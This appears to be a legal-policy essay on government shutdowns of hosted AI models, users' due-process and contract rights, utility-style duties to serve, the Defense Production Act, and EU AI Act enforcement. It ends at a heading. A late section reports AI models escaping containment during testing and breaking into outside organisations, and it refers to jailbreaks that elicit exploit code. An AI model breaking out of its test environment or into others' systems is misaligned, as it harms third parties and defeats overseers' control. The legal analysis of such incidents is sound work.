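In 2024, Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. Some of the app's about 170 million American users sued alongside the company. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025). It assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. It then applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's main concern was that China could collect data on Americans through the app, not what people posted there.

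The users proposed less drastic measures, such as limits on sharing data. The Court answered that a law can survive intermediate scrutiny even if it is not the least restrictive option. It also gave considerable weight to the government's predictions about what China might do. Under this decision, even an enormously popular service can be restricted on national security grounds, and users can't defeat the restriction just by proposing a milder one.

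The TikTok decision is a much weaker precedent for an order like the one in June. Congress passed the TikTok law after years of investigation and negotiation, and the law gave the company 270 days to find a buyer. It dealt with a foreign adversary's control over a service, which a sale would end. Commerce acted against an American company by letter, with immediate effect and no public findings. The Court also stressed that its decision was narrow and depended on TikTok's particular circumstances.

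In a free-speech case over a hosted model, much would depend on whether the developer can reliably filter out exploit code. If it can, a shutdown suppresses a great deal of lawful speech for little extra security, and *Packingham* favours the users. If nobody can, the government can argue that no narrower measure would work as well, and *TikTok* suggests that a court would take that argument seriously.

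### What does the contract promise?

In *O'Bannon*, the Court mentioned that the residents might have a damages claim against the nursing home, depending on their contracts. AI customers can also look to their contracts, but these will seldom help much. Standard terms for hosted software usually let the provider suspend the service when the law forbids it or when there is a security risk. They also tend to exclude liability for lost profits and cap liability for other losses, often at the amount the customer has recently paid. Many let the provider retire a particular model after some notice, so a customer may have no right to that model.

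Even without such terms, contract law excuses a party when a government order makes performance impracticable. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, applies this rule to orders that later turn out to be invalid, provided the party acted in good faith. A provider therefore doesn't have to challenge a doubtful order in court before obeying it.

A party cannot use the excuse if it caused the problem. If regulators suspend a model because its developer ignored a known flaw in its filter, customers could argue that the developer is at fault and should pay. American users of Fable 5 could have tried a related argument in June, since they lost access only because Anthropic had no way to check nationality. Anthropic could reply that no reasonable company would have expected to need such a check, since the government had never before barred foreigners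 from a public AI model, although that reply will be less convincing the next time the government does so.

Customers who paid in advance for a service they never received can often recover the money. For most individuals the amount would be small, since Anthropic's subscribers lost only Fable 5 and kept the rest of their plans.

A contract protects a customer even less against the government. During the First World War, a company called Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate at a good price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output. Omnia sought compensation for the lost contract. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it, and so owed Omnia nothing. If Legion had sought compensation for its "contractual right and license" to Fable 5, it would have faced the same objection.

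Large customers can negotiate better terms in advance. A hospital, for example, could ask for a guaranteed fallback model, prompt notice of any government demand that the provider may lawfully disclose, and the right to leave without penalty after a set number of days. A company that builds its product on someone else's model should also check what it has promised its own customers, because it will bear the loss alone if its supplier is excused from liability and it is not.

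### Right-to-compute laws

Some states have tried to protect users by statute. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025, covers the private ownership and use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes. The term includes software, platforms and machine learning as well as hardware, so the Act arguably covers the use of a hosted model. Any government restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest, which the Act defines as one that officials cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include action against fraud and harmful deepfakes.

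This test is close to strict scrutiny, and it applies whether or not the restricted activity counts as speech. If Montana officials tried to suspend a model statewide because of a jailbreak, they would have to explain why blocking the dangerous requests was not enough. A user would have a better case under the Montana test than under *TikTok v. Garland*, which did not require the government to choose the least restrictive option.

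The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has promoted a law similar to Montana's. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio proposed their own versions in 2025. New Hampshire's was a constitutional amendment, which would be harder to undo than Montana's Act, because Montana's legislature can override the Act by passing a later statute that conflicts with it.

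None of this would have helped a customer in Montana in June. The Act limits only the state and its local governments, and the Constitution's Supremacy Clause prevents a state from using such a law to block a valid federal order. If the order is invalid, the customer wins because of the limits on federal power and does not need the Act.

A Montana customer might also argue that the Act creates a property right in AI services. The Crafts' property right came from Tennessee law, which required utilities to keep serving customers unless they had good cause to stop, and perhaps a state could create a similar right for AI users. But Montana has told its own officials not to interfere and has placed no such duty on AI companies.

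## Could AI companies be placed under a duty to serve, as utilities are?

The Crafts had a right to continued electricity because Tennessee law obliged their utility to keep serving them. No American law places AI companies under a *duty to serve*, an obligation to supply everyone who asks on fair terms, though Congress could create one. The part of utility law that would help AI users most is the fairly modest rule that a company needs permission before it withdraws a service. Present evidence gives much less support for controlling AI companies' prices or making them accept every customer.

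### What utility law requires

Utility law developed around railways, telephone networks, gas pipelines and similar businesses, whose customers often had only one supplier. Many of these businesses are *common carriers*, which offer to carry goods, people or messages for the general public. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) traces a similar duty to serve, imposed on English innkeepers, back to at least the fourteenth century.

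A company may need a licence, usually called a certificate of public convenience and necessity, to enter the market. The regulator can refuse one if, for example, a second pipeline would only duplicate the first. Once in business, the company has to serve the public. The Communications Act of 1934 requires telephone carriers to provide service "upon reasonable request".

The company must also treat similar customers alike. Carriers traditionally had to publish their prices, and regulators sometimes set those prices to allow the company a reasonable return. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, explain that equal access depends on price rules, because a company can otherwise exclude a customer by charging more than the customer can pay.

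Some laws separate a utility from the businesses that depend on it. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, so that they had no reason to favour their own coal over a rival's.

Legislators can adopt one of these rules without the others. For example, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) lets telephone companies enter the domestic market without applying first but still requires them to apply before they leave.

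### Permission to withdraw a service

Under section 214 of the Communications Act, a carrier may not "discontinue, reduce, or impair" service to a community until the FCC certifies that this will not harm the public convenience and necessity. The carrier must notify its customers, who can object. The FCC considers how much customers need the service, whether they have adequate substitutes and at what price, and what it would cost the carrier to continue. Applications have usually taken effect automatically after 31 or 60 days, depending on the carrier's market power, unless the FCC decided to look more closely.

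Section 7(b) of the Natural Gas Act is stricter. A gas company may not abandon a service until the federal energy regulator has held a hearing and found either that the gas is running out or that the public interest permits it to stop. In *California v. Southland Royalty* (1978), an oil company's lease on land in Texas had expired, and the owners wanted to stop selling gas to the company's interstate customers. The Supreme Court held that the owners needed permission because the duty to continue the service outlasted the lease. Congress later exempted gas producers from this rule, but it still applies to pipelines.

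These rules fit a change in AI access best because they protect people who are about to lose a service they rely on. A ban on discrimination would not stop a developer from withdrawing a model from everyone, because that would treat all customers the same.

Under an AI version of section 214, a developer that wanted to retire a model would notify its customers and a regulator. The regulator could approve quickly if the replacement did the same work, but might require the developer to keep the old model available for a few more months if hospitals had to retest their software. Section 214 exempts equipment changes that do not make the service worse. That exemption would be harder to apply to AI, because a new model can be better at almost everything and still break a product that relied on the old one's exact behaviour.

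An AI version of section 214 would give customers a right to be heard, which the Constitution does not give them under *O'Bannon*. But section 214 binds carriers, not the officials who order a shutdown. If an AI version had existed in June, Anthropic could have faced one law that required it to stop serving some customers and another that required it to keep serving them until a regulator let it stop. Congress could copy the provision in section 214 that lets the FCC authorise an emergency withdrawal without the usual procedure. It could also require officials who order a shutdown to consider what substitutes users have and how long they need to switch.

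Such a rule would tie up chips that developers could use for new models, though a short time limit, like the FCC's, would deal with that problem. The rule would also need a safety exception, because no developer should have to keep a model online after finding that it helps people build weapons.

### The argument from natural monopoly

Most proposals for treating AI companies like utilities respond to worries about competition, not to shutdowns. A *natural monopoly* exists when one company can supply a whole market more cheaply than two could, however the two divide it. Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to answer everybody's questions. One company could serve the whole market for $6 billion, but two would spend $7 billion in total, because each would have to train a model.

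Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning has this cost structure, and that a popular model collects more data from its users, which helps its developer improve it and attract still more users. In a joint article, Narechania and Sitaraman conclude that rules set in advance would work better than antitrust lawsuits brought after the harm.

Narechania and Sitaraman suggest applying equal-access rules to large general-purpose models and their APIs. A model provider would have to sell access to software developers generally and give its competitors the same terms as its own products. They would also consider separating cloud computing from the businesses that run on it, so that a company such as Google could no longer both rent out computing power and make AI models. Separation is easier to enforce than equal treatment because the regulator only has to check which businesses a company is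 in. To enforce equal treatment, it has to examine the company's conduct or wait for customers to complain, which they may be afraid to do.

They also suggest requiring competitors to train a shared model on data that each keeps on its own computers, so that no company alone benefits from what its users reveal.

### The neutrality proposal

*AI Neutrality*, which the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published in January 2026, contains a narrower draft statute that would neither set prices nor break up companies. A provider could not unreasonably discriminate among "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, reliability or access to particular versions of a model. It could still sell faster service at a higher price to anyone willing to pay. It would have to publish its prices and its policies on denying service. The draft would also forbid it to:

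- bundle a model with a product that the model does not need;
- favour companies it has a stake in when computing power is scarce;
- charge customers for switching models or using several at once;
- use confidential business information from a customer's app to compete with that app.

The draft has no size threshold, so these duties would apply to a tiny start-up as well as to OpenAI.

Ramzanali and Rajan's main example is Windsurf, which makes an AI coding assistant. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was cutting off direct access to some Claude models. Anthropic cited limited capacity, but its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold its own coding assistant. Some frustrated users left Windsurf,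 and OpenAI never completed the purchase.

Ramzanali and Rajan believe their rule would have prevented the cutoff. It probably would have, but Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join its main rival was not "similarly situated" to its other customers. Congress would need to specify in the statute whether such a company is. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, repeat the call for a ban on unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality.

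The Vanderbilt draft does not require approval before a provider discontinues a model. A provider that gave all its customers five days' notice would apparently comply.

### Does the evidence support utility regulation?

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that high training costs do not keep competitors out for long. Training the best model is very expensive, but training one nearly as good soon becomes much cheaper. OpenAI reported spending over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train V3, a better model, though that figure excludes the research that made the lower cost possible.

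They expect this pattern to continue, partly because training costs have been halving about every eight months. If the cost of laying track had fallen that quickly in the nineteenth century, a rival railway could have waited a few years and built its own line cheaply. A model's ability also rises slowly as developers add computing power, so a company that spends much less can still come close to the leader. They also think user data matters less than it did, because developers now improve models largely by having them practise on problems with checkable answers.

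Prices have fallen too. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for its o3 model, but $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025. The price of a given level of ability has continued to fall in 2026. A price cap set at the o3 level would have had no effect after a few months.

Customers have also moved between providers. Ramzanali and Rajan cite figures from the investment firm Menlo Ventures in which OpenAI's share of spending on model access fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, when Anthropic had 40% and Google 21%. A natural monopolist would not normally lose its lead so fast. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of temporary monopolies can still harm the businesses that depend on each leader in turn. They have a point, because market-wide figures do not show whether one company can change models in five days. Windsurf now offers its users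 more than 20 models, but it still lost customers because it lost direct access to one supplier's models.

Goldstein and Salib are least convincing on fixed costs. They compare a training run of about $1 billion with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. But a developer has to keep paying for research, failed experiments and new training runs to stay competitive, and Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies were losing money. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* cites an estimate that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon will spend $610 billion on capital projects in 2026. It also reports that Amodei accepts that the market is an oligopoly and attributes this to the cost of developing models.

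Experts also disagree about open-weight models. Brookings does not consider the Chinese and French ones significant players. As a judgement of their ability, this is hard to accept now that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has largely caught up with leading American models. Narechania and Sitaraman make a better objection that open software still depends on computing power that a few large companies control. Those companies can also use open software to extend their dominance, as Google did with Android.

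The evidence fits a competitive oligopoly better than a natural monopoly. Even if AI became a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would advise the government to do nothing for now, because nobody can predict which research will succeed and a regulator that set quality standards would have to guess. This is a good argument against controlling prices and quality, but a weak one against requiring companies to give notice before they withdraw a model, since the regulator would not need to predict anything.

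### How far does the telephone comparison go?

The blogger vrypan (2026) argues in *LLMs should be common carriers* that AI companies should be treated like telephone companies, which can charge for access but cannot forbid customers to use their networks to build a competing service. In vrypan's view, AI customers should likewise be free to use a model's answers for any lawful purpose, including training a rival model by distillation. vrypan accepts that this would probably raise prices in the short term.

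AI companies resemble utilities in that people depend on their services, but they differ in how they handle content. A telephone company carries the caller's words unchanged, while an AI company's model composes the answer and can itself create the danger. Federal law makes this distinction by defining telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing without changing it. A service for "generating" or "transforming" information is an information service, which the FCC cannot regulate as a common carrier.

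Ramzanali and Rajan cite the FCC's 2024 net neutrality order, which required internet providers to treat traffic equally, as a precedent for AI. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit struck down that order in January 2025, holding that broadband is an information service. An AI model is even more clearly an information service, so the FCC would almost certainly need a new statute to impose a similar duty on AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission might try to act under its power over unfair competition, but Ramzanali and Rajan expect a lawsuit if it does. *Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2026), given to a Senate committee in July, calls the lessons of telecommunications history "far from perfect analogs".

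Some telecommunications rules help customers switch providers rather than require companies to serve them. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* explains that digital technology let telephone calls travel over cable television networks, and that Congress responded in 1996 by letting telephone and cable companies compete in each other's markets. Other rules required telephone companies to connect their networks and to let customers keep their numbers when they changed provider. An AI equivalent might give customers the right to move their stored conversations and settings to another provider. That would help customers whose provider cut them off, but providers would still be free to choose whom they serve.

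### Does the First Amendment protect a refusal to serve?

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited large social networks' ability to remove or demote users' posts. The majority said that choosing and arranging posts for a feed like Facebook's is expressive, and that a state cannot interfere with this merely to produce what it considers a better balance of views. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered.

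An AI company could argue that it makes a similar expressive choice when it trains a model to refuse some requests and answer others in a certain way. *Moody* does not settle this. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI system decide which posts are hateful.

The speech objection is serious against a rule that affects what a model writes, such as a duty to answer every lawful request, but much weaker against a rule about prices or notice. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Court upheld a law that withheld federal money from universities whose law schools gave military recruiters worse access than other employers. The law regulated the schools' conduct rather than their speech. Similarly, if Anthropic had to sell the same model to two competing coding companies, it would still control how the model behaved.

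### Must a provider answer a dangerous request?

A duty to serve does not have to cover dangerous requests. Airlines are common carriers, but federal law lets them refuse a passenger who they decide might endanger safety. Courts generally ask whether the decision was arbitrary given what the airline knew at the time, not whether the passenger was dangerous. Congress could similarly let AI providers refuse a request immediately and defend the refusal later.

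Telephone law offers a stricter model. If police notify a carrier in writing that a line is being used for illegal gambling, the carrier must cut it off after giving the customer reasonable notice. The carrier is protected from damages, and the customer can ask a court to restore the line. This procedure would suit closing an AI account, but it is too slow for individual prompts because the model would have answered before the police knew about them.

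A filter that blocks exploit code for everyone does not discriminate between customers. It might still violate a rule that guaranteed use for any lawful purpose, since network defenders lawfully write exploits to test their own systems. The same rule would have ended Anthropic's bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Congress could avoid both results by requiring a provider only to give each customer the same service it offers everyone else, including its filters.

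Under a duty to serve, providers that give extra abilities to vetted users would find it harder to defend their refusals. If Anthropic refused a security company access to Mythos 5, the company could claim to be in the same position as one that Anthropic had accepted. Anthropic could defend its choice more easily if it had published its criteria and applied them consistently.

Ramzanali and Rajan want exceptions for unlawful activity, for the AI efforts of hostile countries, and for misuse that creates a fraud or security risk. Their draft statute does not quite achieve this. It provides that nothing in the statute shall "require" a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, that frees the provider from a duty to prevent misuse but gives it no right to refuse service. A few extra words would fix this, but as drafted, the provider would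 have to argue that its refusal was not "unreasonable" discrimination.

A broad safety exception would be easy to abuse. For example, a provider could declare a competitor's app unsafe a week before launching its own. Distillation, which means copying a model through its answers, is a harder case. Banning it may stop a hostile laboratory from building a version without safeguards, but it also protects the provider from an ordinary American rival. Airlines have a safety exception too, and after the attacks of September 2001, the Transportation Department reached settlements with several that it accused of removing passengers because they looked Middle Eastern.

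Congress could reduce the danger by requiring providers to give written reasons for refusing service and to apply the same safety test to their own products. A regulator could review each disputed refusal within days, leaving it in force until the review ends.

Officials could also abuse an exception to the neutrality rule. The Vanderbilt draft would let a provider refuse to serve any company that the federal government has listed as a national security risk. The Defense Department has already designated Anthropic, an American company, a supply-chain risk. Officials could therefore remove a company's protection under the rule just by listing it.

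### Cutting off customers and countries

For now, AI companies can largely choose whom to serve. Under *Jackson*, a private company acting on its own owes its customers no due process. Antitrust law also seldom forces a company to deal with a rival. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court refused to use it to make even a dominant telephone company do more for its competitors.

A provider can also limit access by its customers' customers. According to press reports that Ramzanali and Rajan cite, Anthropic acted in January 2026 to limit the use of its models by xAI, a rival developer that had access to them as a customer of the coding tool Cursor.

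Providers also exclude whole countries. OpenAI blocked API traffic from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would stop serving companies more than half owned by firms from China and other unsupported regions, wherever those companies operated. The Vanderbilt draft would allow much of this because it does not protect customers controlled by a foreign adversary.

The draft is less clear about friendly countries. A provider that left Canada to avoid a new Canadian law would be treating Canadian customers worse than others, but the cost of complying might count as a reasonable ground. A rule like section 214 would at least give those customers time to switch, if Congress chose to protect people abroad. European law instead relies largely on making banks and other essential services plan for the loss of a supplier.

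### When the government orders a company to supply

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the closest thing in federal law to a duty to serve that could apply to AI companies, but the president chooses who benefits. Under the text on FindLaw, the president can make a company accept orders needed for national defence and put them ahead of its other work, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for that purpose. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a president could arguably order an AI company to serve power grid operators first, though the operators could not demand this themselves.

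When computing power is short, giving one customer priority slows service for others. Those other customers could not recover their losses from the provider, because the Act protects companies from having to pay damages for obeying an order.

In February, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic (Bloomberg Law, *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military*, 2026), which raised the question of how far these powers reach. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, considers the government's power to put its own orders ahead of other customers' well established, including for software. The power to allocate goods and services is much less tested, because presidents have barely used it since the Korean War.

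Much would depend on whether the government demanded an existing product or a new one. If it wanted the same model without Anthropic's contractual restrictions, it could argue that only the terms of sale had changed. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the product and that it sells no unrestricted version. Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its usual terms, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

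An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York rejected the request in one case. The FBI relied on a vaguer law than the DPA, so the government would have a better argument under the DPA. Forced retraining would also raise the speech question that *Moody* left open.

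Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected to the threat, arguing in *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA* that Congress had passed the Act to mobilise industry in emergencies. According to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped the idea within days, so no court ruled on it.

In September, President Trump again brought up the Act, saying that it and other existing laws already let the government rein in AI threats. Phillips (2026) reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that experts warn nobody has tested these laws against frontier models.

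The Act's main powers will lapse on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them again. They were due to end on 30 September, but a provision in the autumn's stopgap funding law moved the date (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists a few sections that do not expire, including the one that protects companies from liability for damages.

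## How do European and British rules treat dangerous models and essential services?

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model, or tell its provider to fix a particular danger. The US Congress is still debating such a power, and Britain has no equivalent law. Neither the EU nor Britain has placed AI companies under a duty to serve. Both require banks to prepare for the loss of an important supplier. Those rules help during an outage, but they cannot keep a model running after its home government orders it shut down.

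### What the AI Act bans

The AI Act applies to any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever the company is based. It treats a model, such as Fable 5, separately from an *AI system*, such as an app built on that model. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned practices that include manipulating people into seriously harmful decisions, "social scoring" that leads to unjustified treatment, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. These bans apply to uses, so a general-purpose model that could do all three remains legal, and people can keep using it for other purposes.

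In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans to EU law. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rules if it intends its system to generate such material. It also breaks them if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical changes. Both bans took effect on 2 December.

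The regulation's preamble explains that the bans prohibit providers from selling the technical ability to generate images without adequate safeguards, but should not stop them from developing it. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent misuse or make it sufficiently unlikely, including misuse through foreseeable workarounds. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. Someone who makes lawful images with a poorly protected system does not breach the bans.

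No EU ban of this kind covers cyberattack code. But the Omnibus does set a written test for how good a filter has to be, which Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed about in June. Under this test, a single jailbreak would probably not make a system illegal, but ignoring a reported one might.

### Duties for the most capable models

Articles 51 to 55 of the EU AI Act deal with models. Article 51 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its provider used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the definition of this risk, which must come from the abilities of the most powerful models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread "at scale". Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission. The provider can argue that its model does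 not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can add models below the threshold that do.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 of the AI Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and intrusion. The risks include hacking and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

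These are loose capability controls. The Act does not specify which abilities a provider must remove, so the provider can choose between adding a filter, checking users and delaying release. The provider also does not need anyone's permission to release a model.

The Omnibus left Articles 51 to 55 and the Commission's powers over models unchanged, but it postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that help run critical infrastructure such as power grids, until December 2027 or later.

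### The steps before a withdrawal

The European Commission's AI Office supervises model providers, and its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can start by requesting documents. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if the Office suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Office demand access to everything the provider's employees can see, including the weights, and make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

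*Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to meet its legal obligations, to reduce a risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and end the case. Although the article calls these measures "requests", the Commission can fine a provider that refuses one.

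Under Article 93, the Commission can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article attaches no such condition to a recall, which, like every other measure, only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Officials could therefore need less evidence to remove a model than to require a better filter, a strange result that a court would probably not allow.

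As reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall takes a system back or disables it for those who already have it. For a hosted model, both mean cutting off European users. Recalling an open-weight model would have little practical effect. Both orders apply only to the EU market, so a provider could comply by blocking connections from Europe, which is much easier than checking nationality, without interrupting service elsewhere.

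### What can the provider say, and to whom?

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of an EU product safety law, Regulation 2019/1020. Officials must state their exact grounds and give the company at least ten working days to respond before they act. In an emergency they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the decision. The Fifth Amendment requires similar steps of American officials, but the EU rule has the advantage of telling developers the deadline in advance.

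Fines involve a longer procedure. The Commission sends its preliminary findings, and the provider has at least 21 days to answer in no more than 50 pages. The provider can see the documents the findings mention, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the evidence in full. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For the practices banned in Article 5, the maximum is 7% or €35 million.

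The implementing regulation also lets the Commission act much faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission can then order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case. It needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that on first examination the provider seems to have broken the Act. The regulation sets no expiry date for such an order.

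This power could resemble the Commerce Department's June letter in speed and effect. But the Commission has to identify an apparent breach of the AI Act, and a clever jailbreak of a well-protected model might not be one. The power may also be open to challenge. Legislators asked the Commission to write detailed procedures, and a provider could argue that the Commission gave itself a new power instead. When legislators wanted interim measures against online platforms, they put them in the Digital Services Act itself and required each order to have a fixed duration. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation only sets out when it may do so.

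A provider normally has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul an order. The order stays in force meanwhile unless a judge suspends it. The EU's judges have more freedom over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase.

Customers are not much better off under EU law than under *O'Bannon*. Since *Plaumann v. Commission* (1963), someone challenging a decision addressed to another person has had to show that it affects them directly and individually, because of something that sets them apart from everyone else. Clementine importers failed that test because anyone could import clementines, just as anyone can subscribe to an AI model.

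### How does proportionality order these measures?

*Proportionality* is a general principle of EU law that binds the Commission whether or not a statute mentions it. The Court of Justice set out the standard test in *Fedesa* (1990), a case about hormones in livestock. A measure must be suitable and necessary for a legitimate aim. If several measures would work, officials must choose the least onerous, and the harm it causes must not be out of proportion to the aim. This test is stricter than the one in *TikTok v. Garland*.

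| Measure | What it acts on | What European users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5's original bans | A use | That use |
| The 2026 bans on sexual images | A capability sold without adequate safeguards | That output, or the system until the provider fixes it |
| Article 55 duties | Capabilities that create systemic risk | Whatever the provider decides to block |
| Mitigation under Article 93 | A danger found in an evaluation | Requests that the new safeguard blocks |
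| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Access to the model | Some or all of the service |

Article 93 doesn't require the Commission to go through its measures in order, but proportionality should usually lead it to try milder ones first, because withdrawing a model is hard to justify when a filter would remove the danger. Legislators reason this way in the Omnibus's preamble. They accept that even the narrow bans on sexual images interfere with free expression and the freedom to do business, and defend the bans as "closely tailored". Withdrawing a general-purpose model would interfere with these freedoms far more.

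Courts apply the principle less strictly than its wording suggests. The hormone ban in *Fedesa* survived because judges overturn legislators' complex policy choices only if they are "manifestly inappropriate". In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), EU judges upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not proved that it endangered people and the EU's own scientific committee had not recommended the ban. The judges still required officials to carry out a scientific risk assessment and not act on a purely hypothetical danger. The Commission could therefore withdraw a model before anyone had used it in an attack, but one telephone call about a jailbreak would not be enough evidence.

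### How has the Commission used its powers?

So far, the EU has mostly requested information. By late August, it had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory step under the AI Act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

The Commission has paid particular attention to OpenAI, over the Hugging Face intrusion, and to Anthropic, which disclosed last summer that a model had broken into three outside organisations during testing. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests to leading developers covered outside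 evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month, though the decision might slip to January. Officials wanted to know whether the intrusions had affected any organisation in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Opening a case would not mean that either company had broken the law.

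The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Before enforcement began, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that 40 of the office's 140 staff dealt with AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Some lawyers say the EU AI Act does not apply, because both companies were testing their models when the intrusions happened. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a provider places a model on the market. A separate exclusion covers models developed solely for scientific research, but it would hardly fit a company that sells its models.

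The first difficulty for the companies is that Article 2(8) exempts testing only before a model goes on sale. If a model was already on sale in Europe when it escaped, the exemption does not obviously apply, even though the company was running a test. The Commission would have to establish for each model that it was already on sale.

Some unreleased models may also count as being on the market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal use is exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission therefore has a stronger case if a company was already using the model in its business than if engineers in California were only testing it.

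The Commission can also point out that the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and a model that attacks a real company is operating in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Neither AI company intended its model to reach a third party's computers, so these accidents do not fit the definition well.

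A better argument comes from Article 55 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*), which requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That reading seems reasonable when the company has a model on the European market, because poor containment in the laboratory is some evidence of how the company manages danger generally. If Article 2(8) excluded everything that happened in a laboratory, the reference to development would have very little effect. But the companies have the stronger argument when the model never reached the market.

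A company could also object that a fine was retroactive. Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, and some of the intrusions happened before that date. The Commission might answer that the duty already existed, or that the company's failure continued after fines became available.

### Britain's narrower powers

No British statute lets officials recall a general-purpose model. The AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' cooperation. The Online Safety Act 2023 does let the regulator, Ofcom, ask a court to order internet providers to block a service that breaks its duties on illegal content or child safety. As passed, the Act covers search engines and services where users can see each other's content, so it applies to some chatbots but not to a tool that one person privately asks for exploit code.

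### What must banks do about losing a model?

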